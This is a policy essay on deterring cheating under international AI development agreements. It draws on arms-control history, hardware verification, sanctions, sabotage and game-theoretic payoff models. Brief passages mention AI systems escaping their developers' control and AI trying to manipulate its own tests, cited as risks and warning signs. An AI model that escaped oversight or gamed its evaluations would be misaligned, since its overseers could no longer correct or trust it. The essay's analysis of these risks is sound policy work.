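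The threat of a return to open racing also deters less as the cheater's lead grows, and once that lead is decisive, there is no race to return to. The threat can fail earlier, because a cheater caught after several months of secret work may start the race ahead. If it can then expect two-thirds of the control instead of half, an open race is worth 1.4 to it, and its threshold rises modestly to 39 percent. But the honest state can then expect only a third of the control, so racing is worth 0.6 to it, the same as waiting. If it were any further behind, it would do better not to restart, and the threat would disappear before the race was lost.

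### Agreements that are easy to leave

If a return to open racing deters cheating only when it is fast, an agreement should leave the honest state free to resume racing quickly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach this conclusion by comparing two kinds of agreement that both rely on a "flexHEG", a secure processor attached to an AI chip. The processor can either prove what the chip has computed or block certain computations.

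In a verification-based agreement, the chips only supply proof of compliance. A state can break the rules at any time, but its rival can abandon them just as suddenly. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size without safety checks. Changing the rules takes cryptographic signatures from all or most of the members, so no state can leave on its own.

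If one country secretly finds a way around a ruleset's restrictions, it can build up a lead while its rival unlocks its own chips, which may take a long time. This makes a ruleset less safe than it sounds. Aarne and Petrie therefore compare agreements by the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win. They think verification would keep that chance fairly close to 50 percent, and that a ruleset would generally push it higher.

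With the modest prize they prefer, their limit for a stable agreement was 74 percent. An agreement based on verification would meet that limit comfortably, while one based on a slow-to-unlock ruleset might not. Nobody has measured the chance for either kind of agreement, but the reasoning fits Gan's finding that a delay of a month or two in restarting can shorten an agreement considerably.

Locked chips might be better if a few hours of unrestricted computing were enough to win, because even an instant response would come too late and preventing the work would be the only protection. Aarne and Petrie do not find that scenario plausible at present. They worry more that when a verification agreement breaks down, both countries will still have huge numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for the most dangerous kinds of training. That prospect makes a return to open racing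 a stronger deterrent, but it also means a worse disaster if deterrence fails.

### The INF Treaty

The closest thing to a test of reversion comes from nuclear arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). Their right to inspect each other's sites ended in 2001.

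The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) sets out the American case that Russia then cheated. US intelligence believed that Russia had begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Russia allegedly ran two kinds of test that each looked legal on its own. It fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests helped it develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied this throughout and accused the United States of violations of its own, including a missile defence site in Romania whose launchers, it said, could fire cruise missiles.

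The United States noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, according to press reports. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, eleven years after its first suspicions. The White House counted nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings, and announced that "violations must have consequences". Withdrawal came too late to stop the missile, which Russia had finished testing by 2015.

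An AI agreement with a one-year response window would fail under a delay like that. In Gan's example, where there is just enough monitoring to deter cheating, even six months of argument about the evidence would halve the useful window and cut the probability of detecting cheating in time from 32 to 17 percent.

The American delay was partly a choice, though. Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", so the United States could keep talking without much risk. A government that thought its rival was months from superintelligence would have a much stronger reason to hurry. It might also have much worse evidence, since satellites can detect missile tests but not an improved algorithm.

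The INF case is stronger evidence against the idea that reversion hurts. In 2007 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could deploy missiles against threats from Iran, Pakistan and China. If Russian leaders valued a world without the treaty as much as one with it, C equalled R and the deterrence threshold was 100 percent. Stephen Rademaker, a former US arms control official, warned Congress in 2014 that Russia might see an American withdrawal as "a reward rather than as a punishment".

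Russia could have lawfully withdrawn from the INF Treaty. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it may have stayed in to delay an American response until its missile was ready. By cheating instead of leaving, Russia kept the United States restrained for a few more years. A state that broke out under an AI agreement would also benefit from the other side's continued restraint.

The United States also had no matching missile ready. It had begun research on one only in late 2017, and critics of withdrawal pointed out that only Russia would be able to benefit at first. The day after the treaty ended, the new defense secretary, Mark Esper, said that he wanted conventional missiles in Asia "sooner rather than later", according to the Arms Control Association. China's missiles had been one of Trump's stated reasons for leaving, so Washington wanted the withdrawal for its own purposes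 as well as to punish Moscow. NATO said that it had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Although Russia had broken the ban, the weapons that the ban had removed did not return to its border.

One older episode is more encouraging. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union refused to ban intermediate-range missiles, and it agreed only after the United States began to deploy its own in Europe. Some analysts think it changed its mind because those missiles could hit Moscow within minutes. On this view, Soviet leaders valued an agreement more once they were in a frightening arms race.

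In 1983 the United States detected a Soviet radar that appeared to violate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union first insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but it stopped construction in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and began dismantling the radar in 1990. The United States got compliance without ending the treaty. This took seven years, but the unfinished radar could not have won a war for the Soviet Union in that time.

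### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, took effect in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. During the INF dispute, some analysts wanted the United States to suspend New START as well, to punish Russia for its violation. Others objected that Russia might then stop the inspections and data exchanges that gave American intelligence some of its best information about Russian forces.

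New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. This left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades, although they had reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, that Washington wanted a better deal that included China, and that the two were not talking. In late September, the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

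Events after the expiry moved more slowly than the word "race" suggests. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, relayed an interview with Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, who said that Washington had not announced an increase in warheads but was ready to load spare ones onto its existing forces and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Gatilov is a hostile witness on American plans, and even he did not claim that a build-up had begun. In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but such a statement does not limit any country's weapons.

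The slow pace is good for nuclear stability, but it weakens the case for reversion as a deterrent. Gan's cheater loses 1.5 because a dangerous and expensive race begins as soon as the agreement ends. Nuclear powers can put off a race because each already has enough weapons to retaliate, and a rival's few hundred extra warheads change little. AI rivals with idle chips and no such protection would probably start racing sooner. But a government planning to cheat might conclude from the events of 2019 and 2026 that its rival would complain for years, leave the agreement reluctantly and be slow to start racing.

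## Can sanctions, sabotage or force add a credible penalty?

In January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests and arguing about how to catch violators, and Iklé thought they had neglected how to respond after catching one. He argued that even excellent inspectors would not deter a country that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

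A cheater with a head start might well accept a return to open racing. Other governments could also impose trade sanctions, sabotage the cheater's AI projects or bomb its data centres. Any of these could provide the added penalty F, but only if the cheater believed they would carry it out.

### Why governments hesitate

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND study, Iklé sorted the possible reactions to a violation into four kinds. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might respond politically, take military measures to restore the position it would have held without the agreement, or take military measures that went further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains that Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public's memory is short. Iklé thought sanctions would restrain cautious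 violators more than adventurous ones and would fail without military measures behind them.

Restoring the old balance would not deter much either. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If a rival destroys a hidden AI programme and both states return to the agreement, the cheater fares much as if it had been forgiven. It loses only its development costs of 0.8 and ends up with 2.5 − 0.8 = 1.7. The deterrence threshold then rises from 32 percent to 0.7 / (3.2 − 1.7), or 47 percent.

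Iklé preferred a reaction that would leave the violator worse off in the long run. The injured country would treat the breach as proof of hostile intent, abandon restraint and spend heavily on its own forces. This required what he called a "double sacrifice" from the country's citizens, who would have to pay more for defence and accept a more dangerous competition.

He doubted that democracies would make that sacrifice. A government might have other plans for its relations with the violator and be unwilling to risk them over a breach it could no longer prevent. Some of its supporters would resist any military response as a step towards nuclear war. It would also need evidence that the public accepted as authoritative and impartial. Roberts adds that the United States later struggled to persuade even its friends, for example when it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical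 and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. A government may even prefer to keep a violation quiet. Declassified documents show that American leaders sometimes did so when they thought a country's nuclear progress was irreversible and feared that others would follow.

Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty between the world wars support much of this pessimism. The treaty limited Germany to a small military, and the country's democratic governments in the 1920s evaded those limits, mostly in secret. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, describe the divisions among the enforcers. The US Senate refused to ratify the treaty, so the country responsible for many of its terms had no part in upholding them. Britain had some sympathy for German complaints, while France wanted strict enforcement. Germany complied more when Britain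 and France acted together, but by 1927 both were tired of enforcing the treaty.

Hitler expanded the secret programme after taking power in 1933 and openly renounced the limits in March 1935. Britain and France only protested. On 7 March 1936, German troops moved into the Rhineland, which the peace settlement had demilitarised. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1955) calls this perhaps the last crucial occasion when other countries could have checked Germany with relatively little effort. That is easier to see in hindsight, because British and French leaders remembered the First World War, overestimated the German air force and did not yet know how far Hitler meant to go. An AI rival's leaders would face similar uncertainty and might have only months to resolve it.

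Koch and colleagues compare this case with three others, in the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. They conclude that the most important factor may be how much each side cares about the outcome. In three of the four cases, the violator generally had far more at stake than the countries trying to stop it. Deterrence had already failed in all four, so they can't show how many governments considered cheating and decided against it. An AI breakout would differ in a way that favours deterrence. If the prize is dominance over everyone else, the injured state has as much at stake as the cheater, provided that it recognises the danger in time.

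### Trade and chips

Sanctions are the mildest of the three penalties and the easiest to begin. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. This threat is meant to bring China into an agreement, but a government could also hold throttling in reserve for a signatory that cheated. The obvious targets would be the cheater's trade and its supply of AI chips.

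Broad trade sanctions work as punishment. They could be severe but would rarely bring a large economy close to ruin. Suppose the harm to the cheater is 0.6, a third of the 1.8 that represents total ruin. If the cheater is sure sanctions will follow, the deterrence threshold falls from 32 to 25 percent. If it sees only an even chance of them, the expected penalty is 0.3 and the threshold falls to 28 percent. For a leader who values a breakout at 10, even certain sanctions lower the threshold only from 83 to 78 percent.

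The even chance may be too high, because sanctions hurt the countries that impose them and need many participants to work well. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries in Iraq's, because neither group felt threatened. An AI breakout by the United States or China would threaten far more countries, but imposing sanctions would mean giving up one of their largest trading partners. Some might prefer to stay on good terms with a state that could soon dominate them.

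A threat to cut off chips is more credible, because a government that has resumed racing would want to slow its rival even if the cutoff achieved nothing else. The cutoff would be mainly denial rather than punishment, since it limits what the cheater can build.

Cutting off a cheater's chip supply may come too late to stop a breakout, because a secret programme already has its chips. Suppose inspectors find a breakout halfway through its 12 months, and the cheater gets no new chips from that day. Its research speed then stays constant instead of rising by 41 percent over the next six months, as it would at Gan's rate of growth in computing power. This delays the breakout by about five weeks, or less if the cheater makes some chips itself or still gets ideas from its rival's frozen models.

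A longer race would give a chip embargo time to take effect, but the threat of one would deter China more than the United States. The United States and its allies dominate the design of advanced chips and the machines that make them, so an American leader tempted to cheat would have less to fear from an embargo than a Chinese leader would. China's best response is probably to restrict rare earths and other materials that American industry needs.

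A threat to withhold something also works only if the other side is receiving it. Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, stresses in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) that a country has to believe it will escape punishment if it complies. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. If those restrictions stayed in place under an agreement, Washington would have little left to cut off, and China would bear part of the penalty even while complying. An agreement that supplied chips to audited data centres would give both governments something to lose, though a signatory could stockpile those chips for a later breakout.

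Graduated sanctions could deal with smaller breaches. If signatories agreed beforehand on the response to a late declaration, a missing batch of chips or a hidden data centre, they would have less to argue about afterwards. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify the likeliest violations and prepare responses before signing, and that they never set a limit they are unwilling to enforce. They add that politicians may not want to be seen preparing for a new partner to cheat.

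### Sabotage as a standing threat

Sabotage targets the AI project itself and can act faster than sanctions. Hendrycks and colleagues build a strategy around it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence would disable the rival's project before it succeeded. If every major power expected this, none would have much reason to try. The responses escalate from covert interference to open attacks on AI facilities, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI.

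*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as preemption, similar to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, instead threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, and only the top of its escalation ladder adds punishment.

Delaney estimates that such a system would have about a 25 percent chance of restraining the United States. He multiplies the 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment by a 60 percent chance that it would then act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and by a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how quickly a threat weakens when it depends on successive decisions by several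 governments.

Even a delay of six months could be valuable under an agreement. If sabotage set the cheater back by six months as soon as inspectors found the project, it would offset six months of argument over the evidence. The chance of timely detection would then rise from 17 percent to 32 percent, which is what it would be without the argument. Sabotage could not raise it further, because inspectors would still have to find the project first.

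Covert sabotage might also be easier to approve than a public withdrawal, because a leader could order it on evidence too weak or too secret to publish, and stop it if the suspicion proved wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody can prove who was responsible. But the lower rungs of the ladder are supposed to warn a cheater to stop, and deniable sabotage is a poor warning because the cheater may mistake it for a technical fault.

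A pause would also make the honest state an easy target. Its chips would sit in declared data centres that foreign inspectors had visited, while the cheater's best machines would be at undeclared sites. A cheater that expected to be caught could sabotage the honest state's programme before it could restart.

### Can a government sabotage what it can barely see?

Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns a world without inspectors, where governments must judge each other's progress mainly by spying. AI Frontiers published a detailed version of this criticism in 2025. Advances in algorithms can be hidden, a breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it, and work spread over many laboratories is hard to follow. Spying on a rival's AI can also look like an attempt to steal it, which raises tensions.

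A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. A government might see a rival buying chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that it was racing to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new design and lose its independence. If each side knows that the other fears missing a threat, each has a reason to strike early.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would carry these dangers, with or without their strategy. They also think fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice. They want governments to develop inspections and other checks so they don't have to rely on spies.

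*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group that favours halting frontier AI development, finds that this plan is circular. States would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but they would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. An agreement that begins with inspectors in place avoids this problem. States could then use sabotage in response to evidence or a refusal of access, rather than guessing from satellite pictures.

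The critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line. A rival could increase the share of AI research done by machines a little each month, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line. MIRI considers this far too late, because a country that reached that point might be very close to a decisive weapon.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still work. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Delaney similarly points out that no published rule specifies when allied pilots should shoot down Russian aircraft near NATO territory. But everybody would notice such a cyberattack, while a state that cheats through gradual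 changes inside a laboratory has much more room to test how far it can go.

An arms control agreement can set better red lines. MIRI recommends drawing them earlier, around chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that governments agree on warning signs, such as unusual increases in computing or AI that tries to manipulate its own tests, and slow down when these appear. Governments could recognise an undeclared data centre more easily than a dangerous idea, and could more easily explain why they attacked it.

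### Hardening, delay and escalation

A determined cheater could protect its project by dispersing it, burying it or improving its security. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and security at most AI companies is poor. Protection also takes chips, engineers and time away from research. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid heavily hardening their projects, because a rival could think they were preparing to break out. Hendrycks and colleagues also favour building data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

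MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it, because developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model and disconnect machines once they notice an attack. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, is probably the best-known act of sabotage against a weapons programme, yet it affected perhaps 11 percent of the machines it could have affected. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed AI development on both sides, but even air strikes did not stop it. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample. The players also did not face the losses that a real conflict would cause.

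Sabotage may not deter a country if it only delays the country's project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue, as Hendrycks and Khoja report, that a country loses its project whether it gives it up for fear of sabotage or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Iklé saw the same problem with restorative measures.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. They argue that sabotage would make the state's most dangerous methods harder to pursue and force it to spend on protection, and that a state that pressed on would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it is less convincing as an account of deterrence, because a leader who sees a real chance of dominance may accept delay and extra spending.

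The most severe forms of escalation would do more damage, but threats to use them are less credible. MIRI thinks MAIM would eventually have to rely on broader attacks to deter states, replacing a fairly stable kind of threat with a much more dangerous one. Delaney notes that attacks on AI facilities could damage a country's wider economy and military, so they might provoke a stronger response than the attacker intended. China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so an American president might assume the next one was a bluff. China could prove it was serious by escalating gradually, but this would use up the time available to respond.

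Some analysts would abandon these threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want AI infrastructure that can survive an attack. Their advice conflicts with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, because protecting data centres makes honest states safer but also makes cheaters harder to stop. An agreement could partly reconcile the two positions by allowing protection at declared and inspected sites while treating any fortified undeclared site as a serious breach.

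### Military strikes

In a 2023 article in *Time* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for a moratorium on frontier AI and wrote that signatories should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A coalition of great powers could probably carry out that threat against a small country outside the agreement. But the states most capable of an AI breakout have nuclear weapons, and a strike on one of them could start a war that destroys the attacker as well.

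Whether the injured state would strike depends on what it expects to gain. Let x be the chance that a strike leads to a catastrophic war, which leaves the attacker with −0.2, because nothing survives and it has already paid for the pause. Let G be what the attacker expects if the war does not happen, and A the best it can do without striking. A strike is worth more as long as:

(1 − x)G − 0.2x > A

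which means:

**x < (G − A) / (G + 0.2)**

The table gives the largest risk of catastrophic war that a state would accept.

| What the strike achieves | The injured state could still race on equal terms (A = 1.0) | The cheater is far ahead (A = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides return to the agreement (G = 2.5) | 56% | 70% |
| Both sides race on equal terms (G = 1.0) | None | 33% |

If a strike would only bring a cheating state back level with its rival, the rival has no reason to launch one while it can still catch up by restarting its own AI programme. It becomes willing to strike once restarting would no longer let it catch up. The threat of force is therefore most believable when the threat to restart is losing its value as a deterrent.

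The high figures in the top row depend heavily on Gan's assumption that survival is worth only 1 and complete control is worth 4. If survival were worth 10, the injured state would rather wait than race. It would strike to restore the agreement only if the risk of catastrophic war were below 26 percent, and it would never strike merely to level the race. A government that valued its citizens' lives far above world power would accept even less risk, and a nuclear-armed cheater could exploit that by threatening to retaliate.

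A strike that restores the agreement benefits the attacker most, but it hurts the cheater least, because the cheater regains the benefits of the agreement. To deter cheating, the attacker would have to impose harsh conditions for readmission, but a nuclear power would have little reason to accept them unless it feared further attacks.

Koch and colleagues find that threats of military action may be the best inducement when a government is determined not to comply, but their case study of Iraq shows how badly force can go wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and longer-range missiles. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and in 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it in response, which Koch and colleagues consider counterproductive. In 2003 the two countries led an invasion that did enormous harm,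 and then discovered that Iraq had already destroyed virtually all of the banned weapons, most of them soon after the 1991 war.

Iraq brought suspicion on itself by refusing to account for what it had destroyed. An AI developer could also attract suspicion innocently, for example by deleting records or refusing to open a military laboratory. If a government would attack on suspicion alone, complying with the agreement gives a state less protection, and a state that expects an attack anyway has a reason to finish its secret project quickly.

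### North Korea

Economic punishment clearly failed with North Korea. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 under Soviet pressure but put off inspections for years. After the United States decided in 1991 to remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea, North Korea signed one agreement with the South and another with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to Koch and colleagues, it violated both immediately.

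The Agreed Framework of October 1994 ended that crisis. North Korea agreed to meet its nuclear obligations in return for energy and economic aid. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the US negotiator, credited sanctions with an important part in that decision. But in 2002 the United States learned that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

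In September 2005, a new round of talks produced another North Korean promise to disarm. North Korea tested missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear device that October. The United States tried further concessions, but North Korea abandoned the talks in April 2009 and tested a second device a month later. The Security Council repeatedly imposed sanctions, but in 2017 North Korea tested two intercontinental missiles and then its most powerful bomb so far, which it described as a hydrogen bomb. The UN panel that monitored the sanctions and exposed evasion could be renewed only if no permanent member of the Council objected, and Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024.

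Fourteen years passed between North Korea's first violations and its first nuclear test, so slow detection explains little of the failure. Other countries had far more time to respond than an AI agreement is likely to allow, but they lacked a penalty that was both heavy enough and believable. Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery, so war would have exposed it to immediate attack. Economic pressure was a weak threat because the government was willing to let its people go hungry. Koch and colleagues write that Kim Jong Il thought his regime was at stake, and that he compromised only when he faced military threats, and then only temporarily.

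A great power would have more to lose from sanctions than North Korea did, because it trades far more and its citizens are used to a higher standard of living. But it would be much harder to isolate, and it could complete its breakout before shortages reached the public. If its leaders saw superintelligence as Kim saw the bomb, the North Korean case gives little reason to think economic losses alone would stop them.

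### Iran

Iran's case is more hopeful at first. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The limits were meant to keep it at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which gave the others a response window much like the one in Gan's example. If Iran cheated, the "snapback" procedure could restore UN sanctions within about a month, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

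This penalty was unusually credible because it needed no new agreement among the great powers. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, but the United States withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By June 2025, it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above the 3.67 percent that the deal allowed and close to weapons grade. The sanctions badly damaged Iran's economy, but they also removed its main reward for keeping to the limits.

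In 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran before UN sanctions were restored. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer confirm where its enriched uranium was. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

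Hendrycks and Khoja use the 2025 strikes on Iran as a model of preemption. The strikes destroyed facilities that Iran had spent years building and delayed its nuclear programme, but they did not settle the conflict. The attackers returned to war within nine months, and in the meantime outsiders knew less about Iran's nuclear material than they had before the bombing. An AI programme might recover faster than a centrifuge plant if its models and researchers survived.

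The first three years of the Iran nuclear deal are a better guide to how an AI agreement might work than the years of pressure that followed. Iran had accepted limits on a programme it considered important. Inspectors were on the ground, the other side would have had a year's warning, and Iran would have lost benefits by cheating. The arrangement broke down when the United States stopped providing those benefits. An AI agreement could break down the same way if one government could restore penalties against a partner that was still complying.

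Iran also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and no country has attacked it since. A leader considering an AI breakout could conclude from these two cases that the risk of attack is greatest before the programme succeeds, and so try to hide it well and finish it fast. The United States and China would start in a stronger position than Iran or North Korea did, because each already has a nuclear arsenal that makes an attacker hesitate.

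## Does the risk of losing control of AI make cheating unattractive?

Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes deter a cheater only if other governments are willing to use them. A secret programme might produce an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and that nobody can stop or correct. This would harm the cheater along with everyone else, even if other governments did nothing and inspectors never found the programme.

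If leaders took the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough, they might keep an agreement without anyone threatening them. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a risk of extinction would not stop two rivals from racing, because a state that held back would still suffer any catastrophe its rival caused. Whether the risk deters cheating therefore depends largely on whether the rival would go ahead anyway.

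### A risk built into the breakout

The breakout value of 3.2 already allows for Gan's 20 percent chance of catastrophe when one state advances alone. Letting that chance, k₁, vary gives:

T = 5(1 − k₁) − 0.8

Each extra percentage point of risk lowers that value by 0.05. At 34 percent, T falls to 2.5, the value of compliance. Above 34 percent, cheating is worth less than complying, even for a state that is certain to escape detection.

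The result also depends on how much leaders value survival. If survival were worth 10 instead of Gan's 1, compliance would be worth 10.6 and a breakout 10.4, so a state would have no reason to cheat even at the original 20 percent risk. The two options are equally good when survival is worth 8, twice as much as control.

Few leaders would admit to valuing their country's survival less than that. But a leader who thinks a rival's victory would destroy the regime may not clearly separate survival from control, and may accept a large risk of catastrophe to avoid losing.

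### How much danger would stop a race?

The catastrophe would also hit the rival, which changes the rival's choices too. The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines this in a game between two countries. Both choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. Exactly one of them gets AGI first.

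The first country receives A and the other receives B, its benefit from the technology as it spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also imposes a cost c on both, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers. (This c is separate from the development cost in Gan's formulas.)

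Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country that does the same expects 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating is better when:

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

The left side is the increase in the country's chance of being first, multiplied by how much better being first is than being second. If this exceeds the shared harm, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. If it is smaller than the shared harm, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by abandoning it alone.

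In this example, A = 10, B = 2 and x = 20 percent. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The table shows what a country expects when the shared loss is below and above 2.4.

| Shared cost (c) | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | It holds back alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.4 | −0.4 | 2 |

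If the harm from acceleration is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. If the harm is 4, it does best by copying its rival. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, although restraint gives each country 6 and acceleration gives each only 2. Mutual acceleration is stable because a country that slowed down alone would be more likely to lose and would still suffer the harm from its rival's acceleration.

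Even when the shared danger is too small to deter cheating by itself, it reduces the penalty other states must impose. If the danger lowers a country's gain from accelerating alone from 2.4 to 1.4, an expected penalty of just over 1.4 would deter it, rather than just over 2.4.

Sharing the benefits of AGI would also make cheating less attractive. If the second country received 6 instead of 2, being first would be worth only 4 more than being second, and any shared loss above 1.2 would make mutual restraint stable.

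Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way, though they acknowledge that real governments may not. They also assume that the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second country joining the race added to the danger, joining would be less attractive than it appears in the table.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the rivalry less stable. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative existential and systemic risks.

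### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the danger of losing control of AI is closely connected to the advantage it offers. People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would overpower every existing military. If such a system escaped control, it would also threaten the survival of the state that built it. An advantage that large would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.

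If they are right, T cannot keep rising while the risk of catastrophe stays at 20 percent, as in the earlier calculations with very large prizes. A leader who expects an explosive leap in capability should expect more danger as well as more power. Power and danger would be less closely linked if a state could win with specialised systems, such as an AI that designs weapons but cannot act by itself.

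Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but prefers to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would probably need little enforcement. The 11 percent figure depends on the large gap between 10 and 2. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 4, accelerating gains a country 2.4 whatever its rival does, but it adds the cost of 4 only if the rival holds back. The country therefore needs to be more than 2.4 / 4, or 60 percent, confident that its rival will hold back.

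Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could knowingly accept a risk of human extinction. Suppose the US government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it waits, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Waiting then carries twice the risk of disaster, so the US builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

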